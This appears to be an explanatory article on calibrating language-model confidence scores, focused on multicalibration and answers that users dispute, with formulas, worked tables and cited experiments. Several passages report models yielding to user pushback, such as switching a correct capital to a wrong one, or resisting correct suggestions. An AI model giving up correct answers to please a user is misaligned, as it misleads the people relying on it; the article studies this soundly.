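# Multicalibration and calibration guarantees for AI answers that users dispute

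## Why a calibrated model can be wrong about the answers users dispute

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give each of its answers a confidence score, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct. People can read these scores as probabilities if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right on 80% of the answers it scores at 80%, 60% of the answers it scores at 60%, and so on.

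Calibration concerns averages, so a model can be calibrated over a thousand answers but miscalibrated on a hundred of them. This is likely to happen with the answers users dispute, because users do not pick them at random. If users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, the disputed answers contain more errors than the model's confidence scores suggest, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated overall. Multicalibration, a method from research on algorithmic fairness that enforces calibration on many overlapping subgroups, looks like the natural fix, provided that someone can define "the answers users will dispute" as a subgroup.

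### Where confidence scores come from

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Developers can combine these probabilities into a score for the whole answer, but many vendors of commercial models do not release them. The alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model had to return a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence, where 25 stands for a blind guess. This method works on any model, but the researchers acknowledge that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or a habit of following instructions, and not the model's underlying uncertainty.

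These scores vary greatly in quality. ffrench-Constant and colleagues graded them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). Five of the 15 models did worse than a respondent who guesses at random and always states 25%. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest tasks. A single overall figure therefore mixes opposite errors, even before any user objects.

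### Calibration and calibration error

Some notation makes the problem exact. Let X stand for everything available before the user replies: the question, the answer and the history of the conversation. Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and f(X) is the confidence score. The score is calibrated if, for every confidence level v that it takes,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = v) = v.$$

Calibration requires only that, among all cases with the same score, the share of correct answers matches that score. A stronger guarantee would make f(X) equal the true probability of correctness for each individual question and answer. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this is unattainable. Once the question and answer are fixed, the answer may simply be right or wrong, which makes the probability 1 or 0. And nobody can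 learn such a function without seeing every possible question and answer.

Calibration is a weak requirement. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

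Researchers measure the departure from calibration level by level. At each level v they take the accuracy of the answers with that score, subtract v, and drop the sign. They then average these gaps, weighting each level by the share of answers that fall on it:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_v P(f(X) = v)\,\bigl|\,P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = v) - v\,\bigr|.$$

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups confidence scores into bins because real scores seldom repeat exactly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and warned that the result depends on that choice. Detommaso and colleagues square the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of taking their absolute values. Both methods prevent gaps at different confidence levels from canceling. For example, if a model is 80% correct both when it claims 90% confidence and when it claims 70%, with equally many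 answers at each level, its average confidence equals its average accuracy, but its ECE is 10 percentage points.

Errors can still cancel within a single confidence level. Detommaso and colleagues imagine a model that answers questions about the capitals of US states and also supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. Suppose it gives both kinds of answer a score of 80%, but is right on 99% of the capitals and 61% of the citations. With equal numbers of each, 80% of the answers are correct and the calibration error is zero, but the score is off by 19 points on both topics. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) shows the same problem with four question-and-answer pairs, and argues that a user who gets an answer with a score wants to know how often *similar* answers with that score are right.

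The problem also appears in measurements. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return decisions with confidence scores, reports that one model had an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Some of that gap will be sampling noise, since the audit used 15 bins and included scenarios with as few as 30 items, and a small sample spread over many bins produces some error even when the score is perfectly calibrated. For the models without fine-tuning, the median scenario in Portuguese still had an ECE about three times the overall figure.

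### What counts as a disputed answer

A topic such as dates and times can be identified from the question, but a dispute happens only after the answer. Let C be 1 if the user's next message contests the answer, asserts an error in it or offers a rival answer, and 0 otherwise. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) applied this definition, which it calls "challenging", to 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's reply from two public collections of real conversations, ShareChat and WildChat.

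Biswas and Lin separate challenging from "checking", in which the user asks for evidence or confirmation without offering a competing answer. "What is your source?" and a bare "Are you sure?" are checks. In their example, an assistant states that applications close on Friday. A user who asks where the notice gives that date is checking, while one who replies that the notice gives Monday is challenging. A message that does both counts as a challenge. This definition therefore counts "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" as a dispute because of its first half. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses that message as its example of pressure without new information.

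The label applies whether or not the user is right. If the definition counted only justified objections, C would depend on whether the answer was correct, and the inquiry would be circular.

The definition misses users who spot an error and leave or look the matter up elsewhere, and a bare "no" can be too ambiguous to classify. Biswas and Lin had a language model assign the labels. A human reviewer agreed with 92% of the "challenging" labels in a sample, but Biswas and Lin did not estimate how many real challenges the model missed. Huang (2026) uses a different definition in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, counting "are you sure?" as pushback, so rates from the two papers are not directly comparable.

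With C in hand, calibration on disputed answers has the same form as before, with one more condition:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = v,\; C = 1) = v.$$

Among the disputed answers with confidence v, a share v should be correct. Ordinary calibration does not imply this.

### A thousand answers at 80%

If a model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and 800 are right, it is perfectly calibrated at that level. If users dispute 30% of the 200 wrong answers and 5% of the 800 right ones, they dispute 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones. Only 40% of the disputed answers are right, even though the model gave each of them 80% confidence.

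| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Not disputed | 760 | 140 | 900 | 84% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |

The disputed answers are correct 40% of the time, half the rate the score predicts. The undisputed answers are correct about 4 points more often than predicted. Because there are nine times as many of them, this surplus exactly offsets the 40-point shortfall in the disputed answers, and any calibration measurement that pools the two groups has an error of zero.

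The gap comes entirely from the difference between the 30% and 5% dispute rates, not from a fault in the model. If users had disputed 10% of the answers in both groups, they would have disputed 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the score would still have been accurate for the disputed answers.

The two rates in the example are invented, and the little evidence on real users suggests a smaller difference. Huang looked at WildChat conversations in which the assistant explicitly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. After a challenge, users who replied pushed back on 19.3% of the assistant's positions that a language model judged correct and 23.8% of those it judged incorrect. After an endorsement, the rates were 7.2% and 12.2%. For answers given at 80% confidence by a calibrated model, these rates would make 76% of disputed answers correct after a challenge and 70% after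 an endorsement. When a different model judged correctness for 150 of the challenges, the rates were 14% and 27%, which would make about 67% of disputed answers correct. Huang calls this analysis exploratory, and conversations with a clear clash or agreement cover only a narrow part of what people ask chatbots. The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of its effect. A developer who relied on simulated users could easily overestimate that effect, since the main GPT-based simulator in the same study pushed back on 16% of correct endorsements and 58% of incorrect ones.

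### Holding an answer or changing it

The accuracy of disputed answers matters because a model must respond to a dispute by standing by its claim, revising it or deferring to the user (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, illustrates the danger of giving up a correct answer with a model that names London as the capital of the UK, then apologises and switches to Edinburgh when the user flatly denies it. Across 32,340 replies to scripted challenges, the 14 models tested kept their original claim in 65% of cases. The share of replies that abandoned it ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model.

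Whether 0.8% reflects justified firmness or stubbornness depends on how often the disputed answers are correct. In the example above, a model that trusts its 80% confidence and keeps its answer in all 100 disputes leaves 60 errors uncorrected. A model that always gives way abandons 40 correct answers. A 40% chance of being correct is not automatically a reason to switch, since the user's answer may be even less likely to be correct.

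The overall figure can also be too low for disputed answers. Suppose a popular misconception competes with the truth on some topic, and users dispute 10% of the right answers but only 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they then dispute 80 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so 89% of the disputed answers are correct, and a model that relies on its overall 80% gives way too readily. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes both kinds of user: an expert in Italian comics who kept challenging a model until it produced a fabrication he could catch, and another user who dismissed factually correct replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

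Training a model to be firmer does not solve the problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested whether models that are less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, are also less likely to change their answers for good reason. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a source described as reliable made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so much of Opus 5's resistance was a mistake.

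Users' objections sometimes carry information that the model lacks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models rewrite flawed answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. On complaints from real conversations, the larger model fixed the issue in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it, while the smaller model went from 26% to 53%. Another model graded the rewrites, and human annotators agreed with it only weakly on this real data, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. Objections without content seem to help much less. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), they lead models to change correct answers to wrong ones and do not lead them to correct wrong answers.

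Existing experiments on pushback cannot measure how often a model is right when a real user objects, because the experimenters chose which answers to challenge. Alnasser and colleagues applied template challenges to the models' first answers, so a challenge gave no information about whether an answer was correct. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) aimed for a roughly even split between right and wrong answers among the ones it challenged. These designs are suited to studying how models react to pushback.

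Philosophers who write about disagreement have a formula for the probability that a disputed answer is right. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) defends the "equal weight view", on which a person should give an equally reliable adviser's conclusion the same weight as her own. In the version quoted in Wilson's *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, someone who learns that an adviser disagrees should set her probability of being right to her *prior conditional* probability of being right. This probability is conditional on whatever she has learned about the circumstances in which the two of them reached their views, as quoted in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. For a model that has learned only that the user disputes an answer with score v, it is P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, C = 1), estimated before the user replies. The formula applies even if the user is more or less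 reliable than the model. If the user objects to right and wrong answers at the same rate, the probability stays at v.

Multicalibration cannot single out in advance exactly the answers that users will dispute, because its subgroups must be computable from X. The user objects only after the model has produced the answer and the score, and two users can react differently to the same reply. A predicted subgroup could stand in for the disputed answers if people can foresee disputes well enough from the question, the answer and the history. If they can't, the remaining question is what anyone can still promise about the confidence of an answer that a user has just disputed.

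## How multicalibration works

A developer who finds that a model is overconfident about dates can collect graded answers to such questions, measure the accuracy at each confidence level and correct the scores. Doing this separately for each group fails when groups overlap. A question in Portuguese about a train timetable belongs to two groups, so correcting the scores for one group changes them in the other. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) makes the same point about a hospital's risk score, where separate recalibration fails if the groups overlap or are too numerous to list. Multicalibration instead requires the scores to be calibrated on every group in a collection at the same time.

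### Origin in fairness research

Multicalibration began as a definition of fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank that predicts who will repay a mortgage. People in one community are poorer on average and less likely to repay. An algorithm that looks for profitable customers may focus on people outside that community and give everyone in it the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is perfectly calibrated there, but people who would have repaid are still denied loans. The conference version, *Multicalibration* (2018), stresses that this kind of discrimination can arise during training even when the data are accurate.

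Earlier fairness research asked for calibration on a few large groups, usually defined by attributes such as race or gender. That does not protect the qualified borrowers in the poorer community. Calibration on every possible subset of people would require near-perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead asked for calibration on a collection of groups, each with a membership rule that a computer can evaluate from a person's data. The collection might contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes, or every group defined by a small decision tree. The groups can overlap, and none of the rules has to use a sensitive attribute. The qualified borrowers are protected if some rule in the collection picks them out.

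All of this also applies when the cases aren't people. For a language model, a case is one X, the outcome is Y, and a group is defined by any rule computable from X, such as "the question is about a date".

### The condition

Calibration means that the residual Y − f(X), the outcome minus the confidence, averages zero at every confidence level. At 80% confidence, for example, a right answer has a residual of +0.2 and a wrong answer has a residual of −0.8. If 80% of these answers are right, the residuals average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

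Let g(X) be 1 for cases inside a group and 0 for cases outside it. Multiplying the residual by g(X) removes everything outside the group. A score is multicalibrated on a collection 𝒢 of groups, with tolerance α, if

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,g(X)\,(Y - f(X)) \mid f(X) = v\,\right]\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G} \text{ and every level } v,$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over cases. With α = 0, every group in the collection is exactly calibrated. If 𝒢 contains only the function that equals 1 everywhere, the condition is ordinary calibration.

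The function g can be a yes-or-no rule or a weight that takes any value between 0 and 1, so that a case with weight 0.3 counts as three tenths of a case. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) defines multicalibration this way, as calibration that holds after reweighting by each g. If g(X) is proportional to the ratio between how common a case is in a new population and how common it is in the population that supplied the data, then calibration under the weight g is calibration in the new population, provided that the relation between X and correctness stays the same. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) uses this to explain why a multicalibrated predictor's performance after a population shift depends on how well the functions it is calibrated on can represent these ratios.

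### Multiaccuracy

Without the condition on the confidence level, what remains is a weaker requirement called multiaccuracy:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,g(X)\,(Y - f(X))\,\right]\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

The average confidence in each group must match the average accuracy, but errors at different confidence levels can cancel out. The model in the previous section, for example, was right 80% of the time at both 90% and 70% confidence. A group of disputed answers with that pattern would meet this requirement, even though the answers given at 90% confidence deserve no more trust than those given at 70%.

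Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, explain the difference between multiaccuracy and multicalibration using two kinds of inspection. A medical board receives patient files, each with a five-year survival outcome. The outcomes are either real or drawn at random using a program's predicted probabilities, and the program passes if the board can't tell which. If the board sees only the files and the outcomes, passing is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy. If it also sees the predicted probability for each patient, passing is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. In both cases, the groups correspond to the tests the board can run.

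*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies a weaker condition than full multicalibration, in which scores are calibrated over the whole population and multiaccurate on each group. This is enough for several uses that previously required full multicalibration. However, scores can meet this condition and still be miscalibrated on a group like the one above, because cases outside the group can offset its errors at each level.

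### Audit and patch

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave a procedure for making a score multicalibrated. The procedure works on slices, which are sets of cases from one group with roughly the same confidence.

1. Choose a slice and compare its average confidence with the share of its answers that are right, using graded examples.
2. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, add the gap to every score in the slice, keeping the scores between 0 and 1.
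3. Continue until no sufficiently large slice has a gap above the tolerance.

Their version starts with a score of 1/2 for everyone, but a developer can start with the scores that a model already produces. The result is the starting score plus an ordered list of corrections. To score a new answer, a program goes through the list in order and applies each correction if the answer is in the correction's group and currently has the relevant score. Group membership therefore has to be computable from X.

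An example with invented numbers shows how the patches interact. A model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 800 are right, so it is calibrated overall. The collection contains three groups: all answers, answers to questions about dates, and answers to questions in Portuguese.

| | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, not in Portuguese | 100 | 60 |
| Dates, in Portuguese | 100 | 40 |
| Other questions in Portuguese | 100 | 80 |
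| Everything else | 700 | 620 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the procedure could run as follows.

| Patch | Slice | Answers | Share right | Score moves | Cut in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dates at 80% | 200 | 50% | 80% → 50% | 0.0180 |
| 2 | All answers at 80% | 800 | 87.5% | 80% → 87.5% | 0.0045 |
| 3 | Portuguese at 87.5% | 100 | 80% | 87.5% → 80% | 0.0006 |
| 4 | Portuguese at 50% | 100 | 40% | 50% → 40% | 0.0010 |
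| 5 | Dates at 50% | 100 | 60% | 50% → 60% | 0.0010 |

Patch 1 corrects the date questions, but it also takes the least accurate answers out of the 80% level, which leaves the other 800 underconfident. The 200 date questions are then calibrated as a group at 50% until Patch 4 moves the 100 Portuguese ones to 40%. The remaining 100, still at 50%, are right 60% of the time, and Patch 5 corrects this. The largest gap left is on the 700 answers in the last row of the first table, which have 87.5% confidence and are right 88.6% of the time. This gap is within the tolerance, so the procedure stops.

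### Why the patching must end

Since one patch can undo another, it isn't obvious that the procedure ever finishes. The proof tracks the average squared error, which is the Brier score from the previous section. Suppose the average residual in a slice is d. Adding d to every score there changes the average squared error within the slice to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f - d)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f)^2\right] - 2d\,\mathbb{E}[Y - f] + d^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f)^2\right] - d^2,$$

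because 𝔼[Y − f] is d. If the slice holds a share m of all cases, the squared error over the whole population falls by d² × m. Limiting the scores to the range from 0 to 1 can only reduce it further. In patch 1, d is −0.3 and m is 0.2, so the cut is 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018. A direct calculation agrees: the squared error on the 200 date questions falls from 0.34 to 0.25, and a fifth of that difference is 0.018.

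Each patch lowers the squared error, which can't go below zero, so the number of patches is limited. In the example, the error starts at 0.16. If every patch closes a gap of at least 5 points on at least 1% of the cases, each one lowers the error by at least 0.05² × 0.01 = 0.000025, so there can be at most 6,400 patches, however the groups overlap. In general, the number is at most 1/(d²m), where d is the smallest gap worth patching and m is the smallest slice's share of the cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated gaps, which raises the limit by a constant factor.

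The same argument explains why multicalibration, unlike many other fairness requirements, is compatible with accuracy. Every patch reduces the squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any predictor can be made multicalibrated with at most a slight increase in squared error, due to estimation and rounding. They also prove that a large change in the scores always reduces the error.

A patch improves the score when the gap it corrects is real. With limited data, some gaps are noise, and a patch that fits noise makes the score worse on new cases. The risk is greater than in ordinary statistics because each patch moves cases between levels, so the slices in later rounds depend on earlier results from the same data. Drawing a fresh sample for every round would avoid the problem but require far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead put an intermediary between the algorithm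 and the data. The algorithm submits its current average for a slice, and the intermediary confirms it if it is close enough and otherwise returns a slightly noisy number. Since most replies are confirmations, they reveal little about the particular sample, and the algorithm can safely reuse it.

Ye and Li take an approach closer to everyday practice, treating the procedure as a form of boosting, a technique that builds a predictor from many small corrections. The procedure uses one dataset to generate candidate corrections and a separate one to find the worst violation, and it stops when that violation is small. They find that pushing calibration further eventually reduces predictive accuracy, and that stopping early controls the trade-off. In their simulations, random forests, a flexible type of model, often had lower overall error than a linear model but larger bias on subgroups, which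 the corrections are meant to reduce.

### Finding the next slice is a learning problem

A program can check every slice when there are three groups, but not when there is one group for every decision tree of a certain size, because there are far too many. The search then becomes a machine-learning task. The program takes all the cases at one confidence level, labels each with its residual, and looks for a rule that predicts the labels. If the model is overconfident on a group, the rule that defines the group tends to select cases with negative residuals. If no rule in the collection does better than chance, that level needs no patch.

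Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a *weak agnostic learner* is enough for this task, so finding the best rule isn't necessary. If some rule in the collection correlates noticeably with the labels, a weak agnostic learner returns a function, possibly from outside the collection, that correlates with them at least a little. A patch in that function's direction still reduces the squared error, so the stopping argument still holds.

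They also prove the converse, that anyone who can produce multicalibrated scores for a collection can use them to do weak agnostic learning on it, so the two problems are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. For some collections, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time must grow as a power of the number of groups, so no algorithm can be dramatically faster than checking every group. A developer can therefore define a collection that is too rich to enforce multicalibration on in practice.

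### Which groups the guarantee leaves out

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups in the collection. Some groups are missing because nobody thought of them, which a richer collection can fix, and others because no feasible computation can identify them. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient procedure can tell the two halves apart better than chance. The best feasible score is then 1/2 for everyone, which is off by 0.5 for each person.

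There are also groups that can't be identified from the available data. In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a forecaster predicts the weather a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities, giving each day an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in the other. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, as forecast. The first city's mayor complains that her sunny days were as sunny as the other city's but had been given a much higher chance of rain. She is right, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance, and the paper calls it "unreasonable to expect accuracy on a subgroup that is only identifiable a posteriori".

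Disputed answers resemble the mayor's sunny days because they can be identified only after users reply. But sunny days are defined by the outcome itself, so calibrating on them would take perfect foresight, whereas a dispute is a separate event that may be partly predictable from the question and the answer.

### Small groups

Tolerances that look strict can be very loose for a small group. Recent research on multicalibration mostly measures the error of a group by adding up the gaps over all confidence levels:

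$$\sum_v \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X) = v\}\,(Y - v)\,\right]\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G},$$

where the symbol **1** equals 1 for cases with score v and 0 for the rest. For the group that contains everyone, this is the calibration error from the previous section. For smaller groups, the average still runs over the whole population, and the cases outside the group enter it as zeros.

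Suppose that ε is 0.01 and a group holds 2% of the cases, or 20 answers in 1,000. The model gives all 20 a score of 90%, so 18 should be right, but only 8 are. The shortfall is 10 in 1,000, or 0.01, so the scores satisfy the bound even though they are off by 50 points within the group. In general, the error within a group can be as large as ε divided by the group's share of the cases. In the previous section's invented example, users disputed 10% of the answers, so a bound of 0.01 would allow an error of 10 points on those answers even if it were known in advance which ones users would dispute.

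Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by measuring the error relative to the size of the slice. They also close a related loophole, in which a predictor uses so many distinct scores that each covers only a few people and none has a noticeable total error. Their definition is stricter, but it exempts a small fraction of each group, and it applies only to groups above a minimum size, because a handful of cases is too few to tell whether a score is wrong.

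### How much labelled data it takes

For a language model, a labelled case is an answer that someone has graded as right or wrong. Ordinary calibration needs few labelled cases, because a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy is calibrated, and estimating that accuracy to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases. The same rate holds for a fixed number of groups. For example, three overlapping yes-or-no groups divide the cases into at most eight cells, and estimating the accuracy in each cell is enough.

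Once the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, even very slowly, the number of cases needed rises to about 1/ε³. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this many cases are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. The proof of necessity uses data with roughly 1/ε types of case, whose success rates rise in small steps from one type to the next, and a modest number of groups designed so that a predictor can't merge neighbouring types. The predictor must therefore learn nearly every type's rate, which takes about 1/ε² cases per type, or about 1/ε³ in total. By the same measure of error, the guarantee for the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needed about 1/ε⁷ cases.

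At first, the best methods produced randomized scores, so the same answer to the same question could receive 70% confidence on one occasion and 80% on another. Fixing the random choices can destroy calibration. Noarov and Roth give an example with two equally common cases, one always wrong and one always right. A predictor gives the wrong case a score of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the right case. It is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the cases that receive 1/3 are right, as are two thirds of those that receive 2/3. But if each case keeps one of the two scores permanently, the calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth solved the problem with an algorithm that outputs a fixed score and still needs only about (1/ε + log |𝒢|)/ε² cases, where |𝒢| is the number of groups. Because of the logarithm, adding groups requires few extra cases.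 At ε = 0.01, 1/ε is 100, while log |𝒢| is about 7 for a thousand groups and 14 for a million.

Weaker guarantees need fewer cases. Lu and colleagues show that calibrated multiaccuracy needs about 1/ε^(5/2) cases for a randomized score and, for a fixed one, about 1/ε^(8/3) if the collection is of moderate size. The table shows the number of cases at ε = 0.01. The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are mainly useful for comparing rows.

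| Guarantee | Labelled cases, order of | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized score | 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed score | 1/ε^(8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |

The algorithms behind the last row go through the groups one by one. For collections too large to list, Okoroafor analyses learners that reach the groups only through an oracle, a standard learning routine that takes weighted cases and returns the group that fits them best. The VC dimension d measures how rich the collection is. It is the largest number of cases that the collection's rules can sort into members and non-members in every possible way. With the oracle, about d/ε³ cases are enough, while earlier methods of this kind needed 1/ε⁷ or more. A learner with unlimited computing time needs only about 1/ε³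 + d/ε². Okoroafor proves that this difference is unavoidable for rich collections when the number of oracle calls is reasonable. At ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000, about a billion cases are enough with the oracle, and a learner with unlimited computing time needs about 11 million.

Checking someone else's confidence scores can be harder than producing good ones. The scores for a group may be too high at one confidence level and too low at another, so an auditor looking for the worst group has to consider every combination of too high and too low across the levels. That takes 1,024 calls to the oracle with 10 levels and more than 10^30 with 100. Okoroafor shows that for some collections of groups, no efficient method can even approximate the answer, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. The difficulty disappears if the auditor has only a short list of groups to check.

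Multicalibration needs many more graded answers for small groups because the number grows as 1/ε³. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points inside a group that holds 2% of the cases, the population-wide ε has to be 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and 1/ε³ is then a billion graded answers. Multiaccuracy on the same group needs far fewer. The bound from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues grows as 1/(α²γ), where α is the allowed error and γ is the group's share of cases. That gives 20,000 graded answers here, multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. These are worst-case rates, and real data may need much less. Still, a developer with a few thousand graded answers can hope to correct a small group's average confidence well before its confidence at every level.

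## Multicalibration applied to language model confidence

To multicalibrate a language model's confidence, a developer needs a starting score for each answer, a set of graded answers and a collection of groups. A prompt has no recorded attributes like a bank customer's age and income, so someone has to construct the groups. Detommaso and colleagues proposed two ways to do this and tested them on four openly available models from 2022 and 2023: Mistral-7B, StableBeluga-13B, Bloomz-7b1 and Flan-T5-base. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the numbers below are for that generation of models.

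### Scores and groups for question answering

The questions came from six public test sets, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects), MathQA and TriviaQA. Five of the sets list possible answers and mark the correct ones. For TriviaQA, each model wrote four answers to each question, and a program graded them by word overlap with the answer key, which can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. Detommaso and colleagues used 80% of the data to fit the corrections and 20% to test them.

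They tried three starting scores:

- **True/False score.** The model reads an answer and replies "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of the two words.
- **Inverse perplexity.** This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer's tokens.
- **Multiple-choice score.** This is the probability of the most likely option, as a share of the total for all options.

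For each question, they kept the highest-scoring answer and used its score as f(X). The highest of several noisy scores is likely to be too high, which may explain some of the overconfidence in the raw numbers.

One way to form groups is to cluster the questions. A separate model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Detommaso and colleagues compressed the embeddings to 20 numbers, added the language model's own score, and used a standard statistical method to sort the questions into clusters.

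The other way is to have a language model annotate the prompts. The paper suggests yes-or-no questions such as "Is the following prompt ambiguous?", each of which defines a group. In the simpler version used in the experiments, StableBeluga2 generated 23 overlapping categories, such as geometry, historical facts and common misconceptions, and the model under test then picked the ones that best fitted each question. For MMLU, the categories were broader versions of its existing subjects. People can easily read and extend such groups, but annotation requires an extra model call for every new question, and its quality depends on the model.

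### Making the patches less prone to overfitting

The unmodified patching procedure from the previous section did worse than histogram binning on all six test sets, probably because it overfit small slices. Histogram binning ignores groups and replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level.

Detommaso and colleagues changed the procedure in three ways. Each patch covers all answers in a group at or below some confidence level, or all those at or above it, so it is fitted to more data. Because the answers in such a slice have different scores, the patch rescales and shifts the scores instead of adding a constant. The procedure also ends when the Brier score on a separate validation set stops improving, or when the next slice is too small. Most of the improvement came from the wider slices, which alone lowered the Brier score on MMLU from 0.252 to 0.227. All three changes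 together brought it to 0.225.

They also tested a logistic regression that takes the starting score and the group memberships as inputs. This method aims only at multiaccuracy.

### How much the groups added

The table shows results on MMLU with the True/False score, averaged over the four models. The Brier scores come from the clustered groups. The last column covers methods that used the annotated groups, and shows the squared gap between confidence and accuracy within a topic, as an unweighted average over 16 MMLU topics.

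| Method | Uses groups | Brier score | Squared calibration error by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | No | 0.305 | 0.091 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.230 | 0.032 |
| Linear scaling (one stretch and shift for all scores) | No | 0.228 | 0.027 |
| Original patching | Yes | 0.252 | 0.041 |
| Logistic regression on groups | Yes | 0.224 | 0.027 |
| Modified patching | Yes | 0.225 | 0.023 |

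Most of the gain comes from recalibrating at all, whether or not the method uses groups. Across the six test sets, the better of the two group-based methods beat the better of the two ordinary ones by at most 0.004 in Brier score, and they tied on MathQA. Modified patching had a lower error than linear scaling on all 16 topics, but usually by little. On ethics questions, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 42 points to 15 with linear scaling and 14 with modified patching. Modified patching had its largest advantage on security questions, where the gap was about 15 points, compared with 19 for linear scaling.

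Adjusting confidence by group can lower the Brier score even when the confidence is already calibrated, because the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and the variation in outcomes within each confidence level. In the earlier example of state capitals and theorem citations, replacing the flat 80% with 99% for capitals and 61% for citations lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.124. The gain depends on finding groups that differ this much in accuracy at the same confidence, and the clusters and categories in these experiments seldom differed that much.

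The starting score mattered more than the groups. On MMLU, switching from the True/False score to the multiple-choice score lowered the Brier score after histogram binning from 0.230 to 0.208. On MathQA, both ordinary methods, the regression and the modified patching all ended with a Brier score of about 0.173, and all four classified 77.8% of answers correctly as right or wrong. A constant score would do equally well, since 0.778 × 0.222 is 0.173. The True/False score apparently contained almost no information about which MathQA answers were right, and recalibration cannot add that information.

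### When ordinary methods are enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, compared ordinary training, ordinary recalibration and multicalibration on five tabular, two image and two text datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. They mainly measured the calibration error of the worst group, using a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins.

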